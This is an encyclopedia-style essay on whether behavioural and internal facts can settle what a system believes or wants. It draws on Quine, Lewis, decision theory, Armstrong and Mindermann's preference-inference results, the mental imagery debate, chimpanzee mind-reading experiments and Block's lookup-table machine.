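# Underdetermination of mental content: can internal and behavioural descriptions settle what a system believes, wants or thinks about?

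## What does it mean for the facts to leave a mental attribution open?

The underdetermination of mental content is a problem in the philosophy of mind about how far evidence can settle what a person, animal or machine believes, wants or thinks about. Two observers can agree on everything a system does and everything that happens inside it, and still give different accounts of its beliefs and desires. Much of the modern discussion grew out of work on translation and interpretation that W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis published between the 1960s and the 1980s. The same problem has since come up in research on language models.

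A woman leaves home on a grey morning carrying an umbrella. One neighbour thinks she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Another thinks she expects a dry day and wants to return the umbrella to a colleague. Both explanations fit what the neighbours saw.

The case adapts Roderick Chisholm's 1957 objection to defining beliefs by the behaviour that goes with them. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. Her act is therefore evidence about the belief and the desire together, and an observer who revises one can still explain the act by revising the other. Background knowledge usually helps to narrow the options. Observers can safely guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, but a language model's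 goals are often as uncertain as its beliefs, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

Each neighbour is making an attribution, a claim that someone has a particular mental state with a particular content. The content is what the state is about, or what it represents as being so: here, that it will rain, or that it will not. Expecting is only one stance the woman could take towards rain. She could also hope for it, fear it or doubt that it will come, and the content would stay the same. Philosophers call all of these propositional attitudes, because each relates a subject to a proposition, the thing that a sentence expresses. ("Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one.)

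If her expectation is stored in her brain as a pattern of connections between neurons, that pattern is its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The word "belief" can mean either the vehicle or the content, which causes confusion. Suppose a robot stores a sentence in machine code whose English translation is "the chemical formula for water is H2O". An engineer could find the string of symbols, trace what the robot does with it, and still have to work out what it means.

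A behavioural description is a full account of what a system does, or would do, for every input. The woman's includes what she would do if the forecast changed or the colleague phoned in sick, even if neither ever happens. An internal description is a full account of her inner parts, their states and how those states cause one another. Nobody has either description for a human being, but these idealisations help in stating the problem because if a complete description of either kind leaves an attribution open, more data of that kind will not settle it.

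### How much evidence is in play

Evidence underdetermines a claim when it is compatible with both that claim and at least one rival. How serious this is depends on how much the evidence includes.

Often the available evidence includes very little. In a textbook example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. That rules out six oranges, but it leaves open whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle the question. The neighbours likewise have only one observation, and if the woman walks to her colleague's office in a downpour with the umbrella furled, that counts against the first story. Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, similarly advises students of animal minds to look for, or provoke, behaviour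 that fits only one of two competing hypotheses. If an animal screams, for example, it may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to think a leopard is near.

A much stronger claim is that a tie would survive all possible behavioural evidence. Physics has a well-known example. Newton's mechanics yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could tell the two apart. Bennett gives a mental counterpart, in which an animal can match groups of equal size, including groups of four. On one hypothesis, it has the concepts of one, two, three and equal number, but not the concept of four. On the other, it also has the concept of four, but a blockage stops it from using that concept except to compare foursomes with other groups. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Since no further behaviour could decide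 between them, Bennett would accept the simpler one unless a wider theory of how the animal's beliefs give rise to one another justified the extra concept and blockage.

Even with the complete internal description added, a tie could remain if content depends on something that no present state of the system reveals, such as its past. The encyclopedia entry on belief describes a possible case in which states in two individuals have exactly matching causes and effects but differ in what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls their proper function, because the two individuals evolved or learned differently. If proper function helps to fix content, someone who inspected every neuron in both heads would miss a difference in what the two were thinking.

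The widest body of evidence is all the physical facts. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every such fact about a man called Karl: his movements, the charges and masses of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since Karl belongs to a kind of creature and facts about its other members may matter too.

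If two attributions fit all the physical facts equally well, they also fit any smaller body of evidence equally well. The reverse does not hold, but it is easy to show only that behaviour leaves a belief open and then write as if all the physical facts did.

### From underdetermination to indeterminacy

An attribution is indeterminate when no fact makes it right and its rivals wrong, not merely when the evidence fails to decide between them. The number of oranges in the shopper's bag was determinate, even though it couldn't be worked out from the price.

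Underdetermination implies indeterminacy only if the evidence includes every fact that could make the attribution true. Quine, who argued that translation is indeterminate, assumed that it does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he held that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about observable behaviour. Someone who thinks inner structure matters as well can agree that behaviour fits rival translations equally well and still reject indeterminacy.

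The premise requires less when the evidence is the whole physical truth. Lewis assumes it, writing that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins", where P stands for the physical facts about Karl. He means that there could not be two Karls who match physically but differ in their attitudes. If two interpretations of Karl are equally correct, they are also equally correct of his physical duplicate. Lewis says that his interpreter, with her impossible knowledge, only dramatises the question of how, and to what extent, physical facts determine mental ones. He is not asking how anyone finds out. He presupposes this much materialism without arguing for it, and someone who believes in non-physical mental facts would reject it.

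Which facts are relevant depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have several views of that.

Functionalists hold that what kind of mental state something is depends on its causal role, not on what it is made of. A hard drive can be plastic or steel as long as it does the right things when connected to a computer. Similarly, functionalists count a state as a belief if perception and inference typically produce it and it combines with desires to produce intentions.

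Representationalists hold that having an attitude means having an inner state that carries the attitude's content and plays the right role. Jerry Fodor took these states to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others compare them to maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers of mind largely accept the representationalist view.

Interpretationists hold that having an attitude consists in being best interpreted as having it, given one's conduct and circumstances. Daniel Dennett, for example, counts a system as a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires captures patterns in its behaviour that would otherwise be very hard to see. The views overlap, since Fodor and Dennett can both count as functionalists.

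### Three diagnoses of a tie

Suppose two frameworks for attributing mental states fit all the agreed evidence but lead to different verdicts. One possible diagnosis is that one framework is right, and observers have not yet found, or perhaps never could find, the fact that makes it right. To support this diagnosis, someone has to name a kind of fact that lies outside the shared evidence and would differ between the two cases, and give a reason to think it matters to content. The reason is needed because an irrelevant fact, such as the woman's shoe size, could also meet the first two conditions.

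The woman herself may know the hidden fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock have argued similarly against Quine that if no fact settled what anyone means or believes, people could not have the special authority about their own minds that they plainly seem to have. This argument is persuasive in the umbrella case. It helps much less with an animal that cannot report anything, or with a machine whose reports also need interpretation.

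The missing piece might also be a principle rather than a fact. Lewis thought that the right interpretation of Karl must satisfy certain constraints, such as making his conduct reasonable given his beliefs and desires. If someone proved that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires satisfied every known constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints, a view he rightly called a credo.

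Observers who favour the hidden-fact diagnosis often rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The neighbours do this when they argue about which story is more likely. John Stuart Mill saw the risk in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that two conflicting hypotheses can account for the known phenomena tolerably well, and that there are probably a thousand more that nobody is equipped to think of.

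Another diagnosis is that the rival attributions really do conflict and no fact makes either of them correct. Failing to find a further fact is weak support for this. The diagnosis needs an argument that the list of relevant facts is complete, and a demonstration that both rivals are compatible with everything on it. Lewis resisted the more dramatic versions of such indeterminacy but thought milder ones hard to deny. Sometimes, he thought, no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do equally well, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. The thief might want the goods or want only to take them, and each description may fit some of what he does and fit the rest poorly.

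The remaining possibility is that the two frameworks make the same claim in different words. Davidson compared some rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. Someone who reports 68°F agrees with someone who reports 20°C, and nobody infers from the choice of scales that temperature is unreal. To show that the frameworks are related in this way, one would want a rule that converts every attribution in one into an attribution in the other without losing any content.

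David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test that does not require such a rule. He starts with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Bystanders agree about every movement but argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one. If "expects" and "wants" are banned, the neighbours can still disagree about whether the woman would open the umbrella in a shower on her way to the office, so their dispute was not just about words. Two people who agree on how a chess program works and on every move it would make, but argue over whether it "believes" that its queen is in danger, may find that they have no disagreement left to state after the ban.

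Chalmers notes that the test of banning a word may fail when the word expresses a concept so basic that people can't state a real disagreement without it. If "about" is such a word in the philosophy of mind, then people's inability to state their disagreement without it is only weak evidence that the dispute is verbal. He also points out that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a substantive dispute over the same sentence, and that verbal questions can have serious consequences, such as when a court decides what counts as murder.

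### Whether, which kind, and what about

A tie can concern any of several questions, and an answer to one seldom settles the others.

The facts can leave open whether a system has mental states at all. Bennett imagines an animal that gives a certain call whenever a black patch appears near the middle of a clear sky and fills at least one per cent of its visual field. The call might be a reflex, or the animal might think it sees a predator and want its group to be safe. To decide between these, Bennett would vary the circumstances. If dozens of quite different sights, sounds and smells bring on the same call, and all they share is that each is evidence of a predator nearby, then the simplest way to unify the animal's behaviour is to credit it with that thought.

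Some philosophers think no pattern of behaviour would be enough for a system to have a belief. The encyclopedia entry on belief describes an alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Representationalists and interpretationists disagree about whether that would still be true if he had no inner representations of the right sort.

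Another question is which kind of state a system has. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Fred Dretske, a representationalist, allowed that the magnets represent something but denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a connected set of representational systems shaped partly by learning. He regarded exactly how rich the set has to be as a matter of terminology, and so gave the two-wordings diagnosis for borderline cases of belief.

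That leaves the question of what the state is about. Magnetic north, deeper water and water with little oxygen all lie in the same direction, so the magnet could stand for any of them. Deciding whether to call its state a belief would not help us choose among them. Some functionalists could accept that a state's causal role might make it a representation while other facts determine what it represents, though according to the entry on belief, this seems to mean giving up functionalism in its full form.

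## Can behaviour alone settle what a system believes and wants?

The neighbours could still disagree about whether the woman with the umbrella expects rain, even if they had a complete description of her behaviour and agreed that she is rational in the economists' sense. Being rational in this sense means she gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility (a number for how good or bad it would be for her), and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

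### Trading beliefs against desires

The expected utility of an act a for an agent is the sum, over all states s, of p(s)u(a, s), where p(s) is the probability she gives to s and u(a, s) is her utility for doing a if s is the case. For any other probabilities p′, none of them zero, we can define new utilities u′(a, s) = u(a, s)p(s)/p′(s). Each term of the new sum, p′(s)u′(a, s), equals the original term p(s)u(a, s), because p′(s) cancels. Every act keeps the same expected utility, so both sets of beliefs and desires lead to the same choice from any set of options.

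One neighbour might think the woman considers rain unlikely but hates getting wet. The other might think she considers rain likely, doesn't much mind getting wet, and strongly dislikes carrying an umbrella for nothing. With suitable probabilities and utilities, the two neighbours agree exactly about what each act is worth to her.

| | Chance of rain | Cost of getting wet | Cost of carrying the umbrella on a dry day | Value of taking it | Value of leaving it |
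|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 |
| The other | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.2 × −4 = −0.8 | 0.8 × −2.5 = −2 |

A new forecast does not help to decide between the two accounts, provided that the neighbours agree about how far she trusts forecasts. Suppose she hears a forecast of sunshine, and thinks such a forecast four times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. By Bayes's rule, her probability of rain falls from 0.2 to 1/17 on one account and from 0.8 to 1/2 on the other. The expected costs of taking and leaving the umbrella are now about 0.94 and 0.59 on the first account, and 2 and 1.25 on the second. The ratio between the two costs is the same on both accounts, and on both she leaves the umbrella at home.

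The argument depends on assuming that the utility of an outcome can vary with the state of the world. This is hard to see in the umbrella example, because she can get wet only if it rains and can carry the umbrella needlessly only if it doesn't. Suppose she could take a taxi, and that on the first account the fare lowers her utility by 0.5 whatever the weather. To match her choices, the neighbour who thinks she expects rain has to say that the fare lowers it by 0.125 on a wet day and by 2, sixteen times as much, on a dry one.

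Someone could reject this by insisting that at least one loss, such as a few pounds, matters to her equally in every state. The new utility of that loss is the same in every state only if the ratio p(s)/p′(s) is too. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the ratio must then be 1, so the rival probabilities are the original ones. With this assumption, her choices do reveal her beliefs. If she will bet a pound on rain at odds of 4 to 1 or better, but at nothing worse, she puts the chance of rain at 0.2.

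The woman's choices cannot establish that money matters equally to her whatever the weather. The rival neighbour predicts the same bets by supposing that a pound is worth sixteen times as much to her when it's dry. That would be strange, but what people value does change with circumstances. Money may be worth less to someone too ill to spend it, and someone might bet on rain as consolation for a ruined picnic. Asking the woman what she expects may not help either, since answering is another act, and she may care more about being right in some weather than in other weather. The reason for rejecting the rival account has to come from elsewhere, such as general knowledge of what people are like.

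Her behaviour still rules out a good deal. If carrying the umbrella is a nuisance and she takes it anyway, she can't be indifferent to getting wet. But this follows only if she acts sensibly to get what she wants.

### When the reasoning may be at fault

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine is used to infer what people want from what they do. They supposed that the observer knows a person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. They explained the policy using a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each state from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality, biases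 and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the person if, together, they produce the person's policy.

Any reward function at all belongs to some fitting pair. To prove this, take a planner that produces the woman's actual policy whatever reward function goes in. Then she might want anything. In the limiting case she wants nothing, every action scores zero, and she simply goes through the motions. (Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds each of its replies in a stored table, is a similar case.)

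Other degenerate pairs fit her behaviour. In one, the reward function assigns 1 to whatever she actually does in each state and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, she is perfectly rational and wants to do everything she does, even when she forgets her umbrella. Reversing both parts gives another pair that fits, in which she hates whatever she does and always picks the action she hates most.

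The same reversal works on a sensible account of her. If P is the sensible planner and R is the sensible reward function, her policy is P(R). The reversed planner, −P, does with any reward function what P would do with its opposite. Given −R, it does what P would do with R, so (−P)(−R) = P(R). If the sensible account is that she wants to stay dry and makes a few predictable mistakes, the reversed account is that she wants to get wet and is almost as bad as possible at achieving it.

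Researchers already knew that even a fully rational person's choices leave some ambiguity about their reward function. Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can remove much of it. More observation does not help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they showed that whatever a machine does to serve the person, there is a reward function consistent with the evidence under which the machine falls short by at least half the worst possible amount.

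Choosing the simplest pair, much as Bennett chose the simpler of two hypotheses about an animal that can match groups of four, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward function turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can have a program much shorter than the policy's own. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The reversed version of a sensible pair needs only a couple more minus signs than the original.

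These results assume a reasonable programming language, though there is no agreed definition of one. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair had the shortest program. Still, the assumption seems modest, since it requires only that a few basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, are short to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to include the strength of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also depends on who is judging. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If this argument fails, and the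 shortest way to write down the woman's policy is to derive it from her real goals and mistakes, then the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't select the sensible pair and couldn't distinguish her goals from their opposites.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Philosophers of interpretation defend a similar constraint, which they call charity. Anyone who tries to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour needs similar assumptions, but has less reason to think that the human ones apply.

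Biology is another possible source for the assumptions. Some researchers treat apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved, which would help to determine the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that anyone could do this in practice. They also objected that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Pictures or descriptions in the head

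Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind represents what people picture. Some thought that it stores something much like a picture. Others thought that it stores an abstract description made up of propositions, the same format it uses for what people read or hear. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between them, because an experiment always tests a form of representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

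His proof divides a psychological model into three operations. Encoding turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation turns one representation into another, and decoding turns a representation into a response. Suppose a rule can translate every representation in the original model into a different form and back. A rival model can then encode each stimulus as the translation of the original encoding. Wherever the original transforms a representation, the rival translates its own representation back, applies the same transformation, and translates the result forward again. To respond, it translates back and decodes. At every step the rival's state is the translation of the original's, so the two models always give the same response.

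This works only if the translation is one-to-one, some computation can reverse it, and the rival preserves every distinction between stimuli that the original preserves. For example, a model that stored only "a tilted R" could not mimic one that stored the angle. Anderson thought that pictures and propositions meet these conditions, since a sufficiently full description can contain all the information in a picture.

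Matching reaction times requires a further assumption about the rival's speed. The rival's guaranteed method adds two translations to the original work, so it must be fast enough to finish each step in the time the original takes. Anderson allowed that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but said that nobody had that knowledge.

Anderson illustrated the argument with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. Anderson's propositional model instead stores a list of facts. For the letter R, the list gives the shapes and lengths of its six line segments, where they meet, and the angle at which the letter leans. The model changes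 that angle in small steps until the letter is upright. Both models take longer with letters that lean further. The propositional model never has to turn its description back into a picture, so it is much less contrived than the rival that the proof guarantees.

Anderson thought that behaviour can rule out most models, because they make false predictions, and that finding any model that fitted the existing results would be a considerable achievement. He also thought that considerations other than behaviour might show whether the mind uses one format or several. If the same laws governed memory for words and for pictures, a single format would be more economical. But computer languages provide special formats for different jobs to save time, which suggests that an efficient mind would have several too. He didn't think either consideration would reveal what the formats were, and he had some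 sympathy with the view that two models with exactly matching operations hardly differ.

That last thought resembles the view that two tied theories make one claim in different wordings. It is more plausible for some purposes than for others. In both models of letter rotation, the person is thinking about an R at a certain angle, and the models differ only in the vehicle that carries this content. Anderson's argument therefore gives no direct reason to think behaviour leaves open what people are thinking about.

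His critics objected that even the question about vehicles has an answer. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected the assumption that a reversible translation relates the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. For example, if one model keeps the exact position of a chess piece and another keeps only the fact that a knight attacks the king, no translation can recover the position from that fact. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credence as an image model just because it can account for the same data. This complaint is fair when a theorist adjusts the processes after seeing each result, but Anderson had already argued that image theorists make adjustments too.

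Pylyshyn (1988), looking back on his dispute with Anderson in *Rules and Representations*, pointed out that a claim about someone's mental processes can be definite even if nobody yet knows how to test it. He also distinguished weakly equivalent models, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strongly equivalent models, which also go through corresponding internal steps.

Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a machine that returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 for 6. It might compute (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it might needlessly add 2n − n at the end instead of n. Both procedures always give the same output, so the output can't show which one the machine uses. But the machine goes through different states in each, and a programmer could say which is running.

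Psychologists often try to infer the steps people go through in a task from how long it takes them. Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people between one and six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, and asked whether a further digit had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they searched through it. But the digit's position made no difference, so they seem to have searched to the end even after finding a match. The timings therefore count against a model that stops at the match, even though it gives the same answers as one that continues. The result is also a reason for caution about following Anderson in using efficiency as a guide, because the brain apparently searches wastefully.

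Anderson could have built a model that stops at the match and then waits just long enough to fit the data. Pylyshyn thought that no sensible psychologist would accept such a model. If one theory derives the response time from an equation added for the purpose, and another derives it from the number of operations, the second is clearly better. This seems to describe good scientific practice, but it relies on a view about how time relates to mental work. Buller argues that such evidence can favour one model only if each kind of state in it corresponds to a kind of brain state. If completely different brain processes could carry out the same mental step on different occasions, we could learn little from its duration. On that view, research on mental procedures has to be combined with research on the brain.

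### Do chimpanzees know what others see?

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have any concepts of mental states. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz's statement of the two main hypotheses. According to the mind-reading hypothesis, chimpanzees have concepts such as seeing and believing, and apply them to others to predict how those others will behave. According to the behaviour-reading hypothesis, chimpanzees have no such concepts and rely on what they know about how behaviour varies with observable circumstances.

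In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2000, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one, which would normally take whatever it could see. According to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, subordinates tended to go after food that the dominant could not see. One would expect this of an animal that knows what its rival sees.

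Hare, with Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, then tested whether chimpanzees also keep track of what a rival has seen earlier. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee and gave the subordinate a head start. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not watched the hiding. In another version, both animals watched, and the experimenter then moved the food. The subordinate was more likely to search if the dominant had missed the move. The researchers also replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not.

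In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) objected that none of this required any thought about minds. They accepted that chimpanzees form abstract concepts of behaviours, such as threat displays, and use them to predict what others will do next. A subordinate could have learned that dominants go after food if they were present and facing it when someone put it there. When a different dominant replaces the one that watched, the subordinate needs only to notice that the first was there and the second was not.

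Povinelli and Vonk object that the mind-reading hypothesis already includes the observation that the behaviour-reading hypothesis uses. If a chimpanzee does infer that Joe knows where the food is, it must infer this from something observable, such as the fact that Joe was there and facing the right way. That observation could explain the chimpanzee's behaviour without the further inference about what Joe knows. New controls would only change which observation the chimpanzee relies on. Povinelli and Vonk also explain why the behaviour looks so much like mind-reading to humans. Human ancestors may have evolved a way of interpreting behaviour in mental terms on top of an older system for predicting it, and people may now apply that interpretation to chimpanzees whether or not it is true of them.

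Lurz calls this the logical problem. In a passage quoted in the slides *Nonhuman Mindreading*, he says that every mind-reading hypothesis has a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis, in which the animal relies on the same cues it would have used to attribute the mental state. *Mindreading Animals*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Bennett, Dennett and Gilbert Harman each identified a version of this problem in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's original article.

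Simplicity can be used to argue for either mind-reading or behaviour-reading. The philosopher Elliott Sober set out the two hypotheses as causal chains, which *Snipping or Editing?* reproduces. Both chains run from the dominant's behaviour, through the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour, to what the subordinate does. The mind-reading chain has an extra link, the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind, so behaviour-reading looks simpler. But, as with Bennett's predator call, if chimpanzees respond in the same way to many quite different signs of what a rival has seen, one concept of seeing might replace a long list of rules. Sober tried to support the mind-reading hypothesis with statistical criteria for choosing between models. Povinelli and Vonk conceded that some imaginary set of data could favour mind-reading in this way, but denied that the actual data did.

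They also proposed a kind of experiment that might avoid the problem, adapting an idea from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first tries on a red bucket that leaves her in total darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then begs for food from two people, one wearing each bucket. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people with buckets on their heads usually behave, because she has never seen any. The colours must be arbitrary, so that nothing about a bucket's appearance suggests whether its wearer can see.

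Chimpanzees have had mixed results in experiments of this kind. They did not beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor. They did better when competing for food, and chose correctly between an opaque screen and an identical-looking one that they had looked through.

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the idea with a test of false belief in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They built on a method that Krupenye, Kano and colleagues had used in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). In that study, apes watched videos in which someone moved or removed an object while an actor was away. When the actor came back, the apes looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find it. Critics of the 2016 study replied that the apes might be following a rule that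 agents search for things where they last saw them.

The 2019 study tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects beside and then behind a white cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and translucent from close up for the other 24, but the two kinds looked identical from a distance. The next day, after a short reminder, each ape watched a video in which a costumed character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man went behind a barrier of the same kind. Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left. The man came back and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds, and an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked.

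If the apes used their own experience, those that had met the opaque barrier should have expected the man to try the original box, since he couldn't have seen the object move. Those that had met the translucent barrier should not have expected this, since he would know the object had gone. The total time the apes spent looking at each box fitted this prediction. Kano and colleagues subtracted the time spent on the second box from the time spent on the original and divided by the sum of the two. The scores favoured the original box more in the opaque group than in the translucent group (p = 0.033), and the bias was greater than chance in the opaque group (p = 0.019) but not in the translucent group (p = 0.42).

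The evidence is not strong. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during those six seconds, so the comparison rests on 13 apes in one group and 17 in the other. The groups did not differ in which box the apes looked at first (p = 0.46). Attempts to repeat this version of the false-belief test with humans have generally failed, for reasons that are still unclear. However, the opaque group's bias matched the 2016 result and remained after the researchers excluded three apes that had taken part in the same version before.

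If the result holds, the simple rule that agents search where they last saw something cannot explain it. Every ape saw the same video, and none had ever watched another individual behave around such a barrier. The groups differed only in what they had learned about the barrier from their own experience. They also paid equal attention to the object's movements, so the translucent group had not simply followed the video more closely.

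A more elaborate rule could still explain the apes' behaviour, as Kano and colleagues acknowledge. The apes might have learned that the barrier blocks the straight line between an eye and an object, and then applied a rule that agents search in the last place to which they had a clear line. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, had already argued that Povinelli and Vonk's proposed experiment is open to their own criticism, and recommended abandoning tests of prediction and instead testing whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves oddly.

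The behaviour-reading hypothesis now holds that the apes learn from their own experience how a barrier affects lines of sight, and apply the lesson to someone else. Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word suggests that "has a clear line of sight to" is not just another way of saying "sees", because the two sides can still disagree about whether apes understand how an object looks to someone. Lurz proposed an experiment to test this, described in American Scientist, using yellow bananas, orange fakes, and a translucent red barrier that makes the yellow bananas look orange. A chimpanzee that understood appearances could expect a rival on the far side to mistake a real banana for a fake. One that tracked only lines of sight would have no reason to expect this, because the rival has a clear line of sight to the banana. Lurz and colleagues have also used mirrors to separate seeing from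 having a direct line of sight, since an animal can see someone in a mirror without a direct line to them. Kano and colleagues cite the results as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation.

Even an ape that understands seeing may have no concept of belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have suggested that human infants, and perhaps other animals, keep track of something simpler called registration, which is a record of where an agent last encountered an object. An ape that thought only in terms of registrations would expect the man to reach for the original box, just as an ape with a concept of belief would. The two apes' predictions should differ when someone is mistaken about identity. For example, someone who sees a bird in a hedge and later sees it on a roof may register both locations correctly but falsely believe he has seen two birds. Kano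 and colleagues recommend testing apes with such mistakes next.

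## Does knowing the inner mechanism settle it?

Looking inside a system ought to decide many cases in which rival descriptions fit its behaviour equally well. Anderson's two models of letter rotation store different things, and an ape with a concept of belief presumably has a different brain from one that tracks only registrations. Behaviour may not even show whether a system thinks at all, which is a more basic reason to look inside.

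### A table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block noticed a gap in the usual case against behaviourism. The rival combinations of beliefs and desires in Chisholm's objection all involve some thought. People can fake pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence (by which Block means thought or reason, not cleverness) could fake it perfectly in every possible conversation. A behaviourist could therefore still hold that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people say to it must think.

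Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In the example, programmers list every one in which at least one party talks sense, perhaps by asking at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and prints its fourth. It can continue this way for an hour, whatever the judge types.

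Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. His conclusion still allows that creatures with processes unlike ours can think. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinistic to call them mindless because their psychology worked differently. Block ruled out one kind of process and admitted that he couldn't say exactly what it lacks, beyond a certain "richness".

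An obvious objection is that the machine could never exist. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the list has 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A branching tree that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say would be much smaller, but if the judge speaks fifty times, it still has about 10^750 branches.

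Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. This is a good reply to a behaviourist who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it does less to undermine behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No table of that size could fit in the universe, so a real system that talks sense for an hour on any subject must produce its replies in some other way, and an observer can know this without looking inside. That other way might still be unimpressive. Block suggests that a small tree and a bag of verbal tricks might do as well as most people, since most people get bored and stop listening.

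Someone might amend the definition to say that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that anyone who does this concedes his main claim, because the new definition puts a condition on what happens inside. He also doubts the condition is strong enough. A computer might calculate the path of every particle in your body and use the result to move a robot's fingers just as yours would move. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent. That seems much less obvious than his claim that the table is not intelligent, since the calculation has a counterpart for everything that goes on in your brain.

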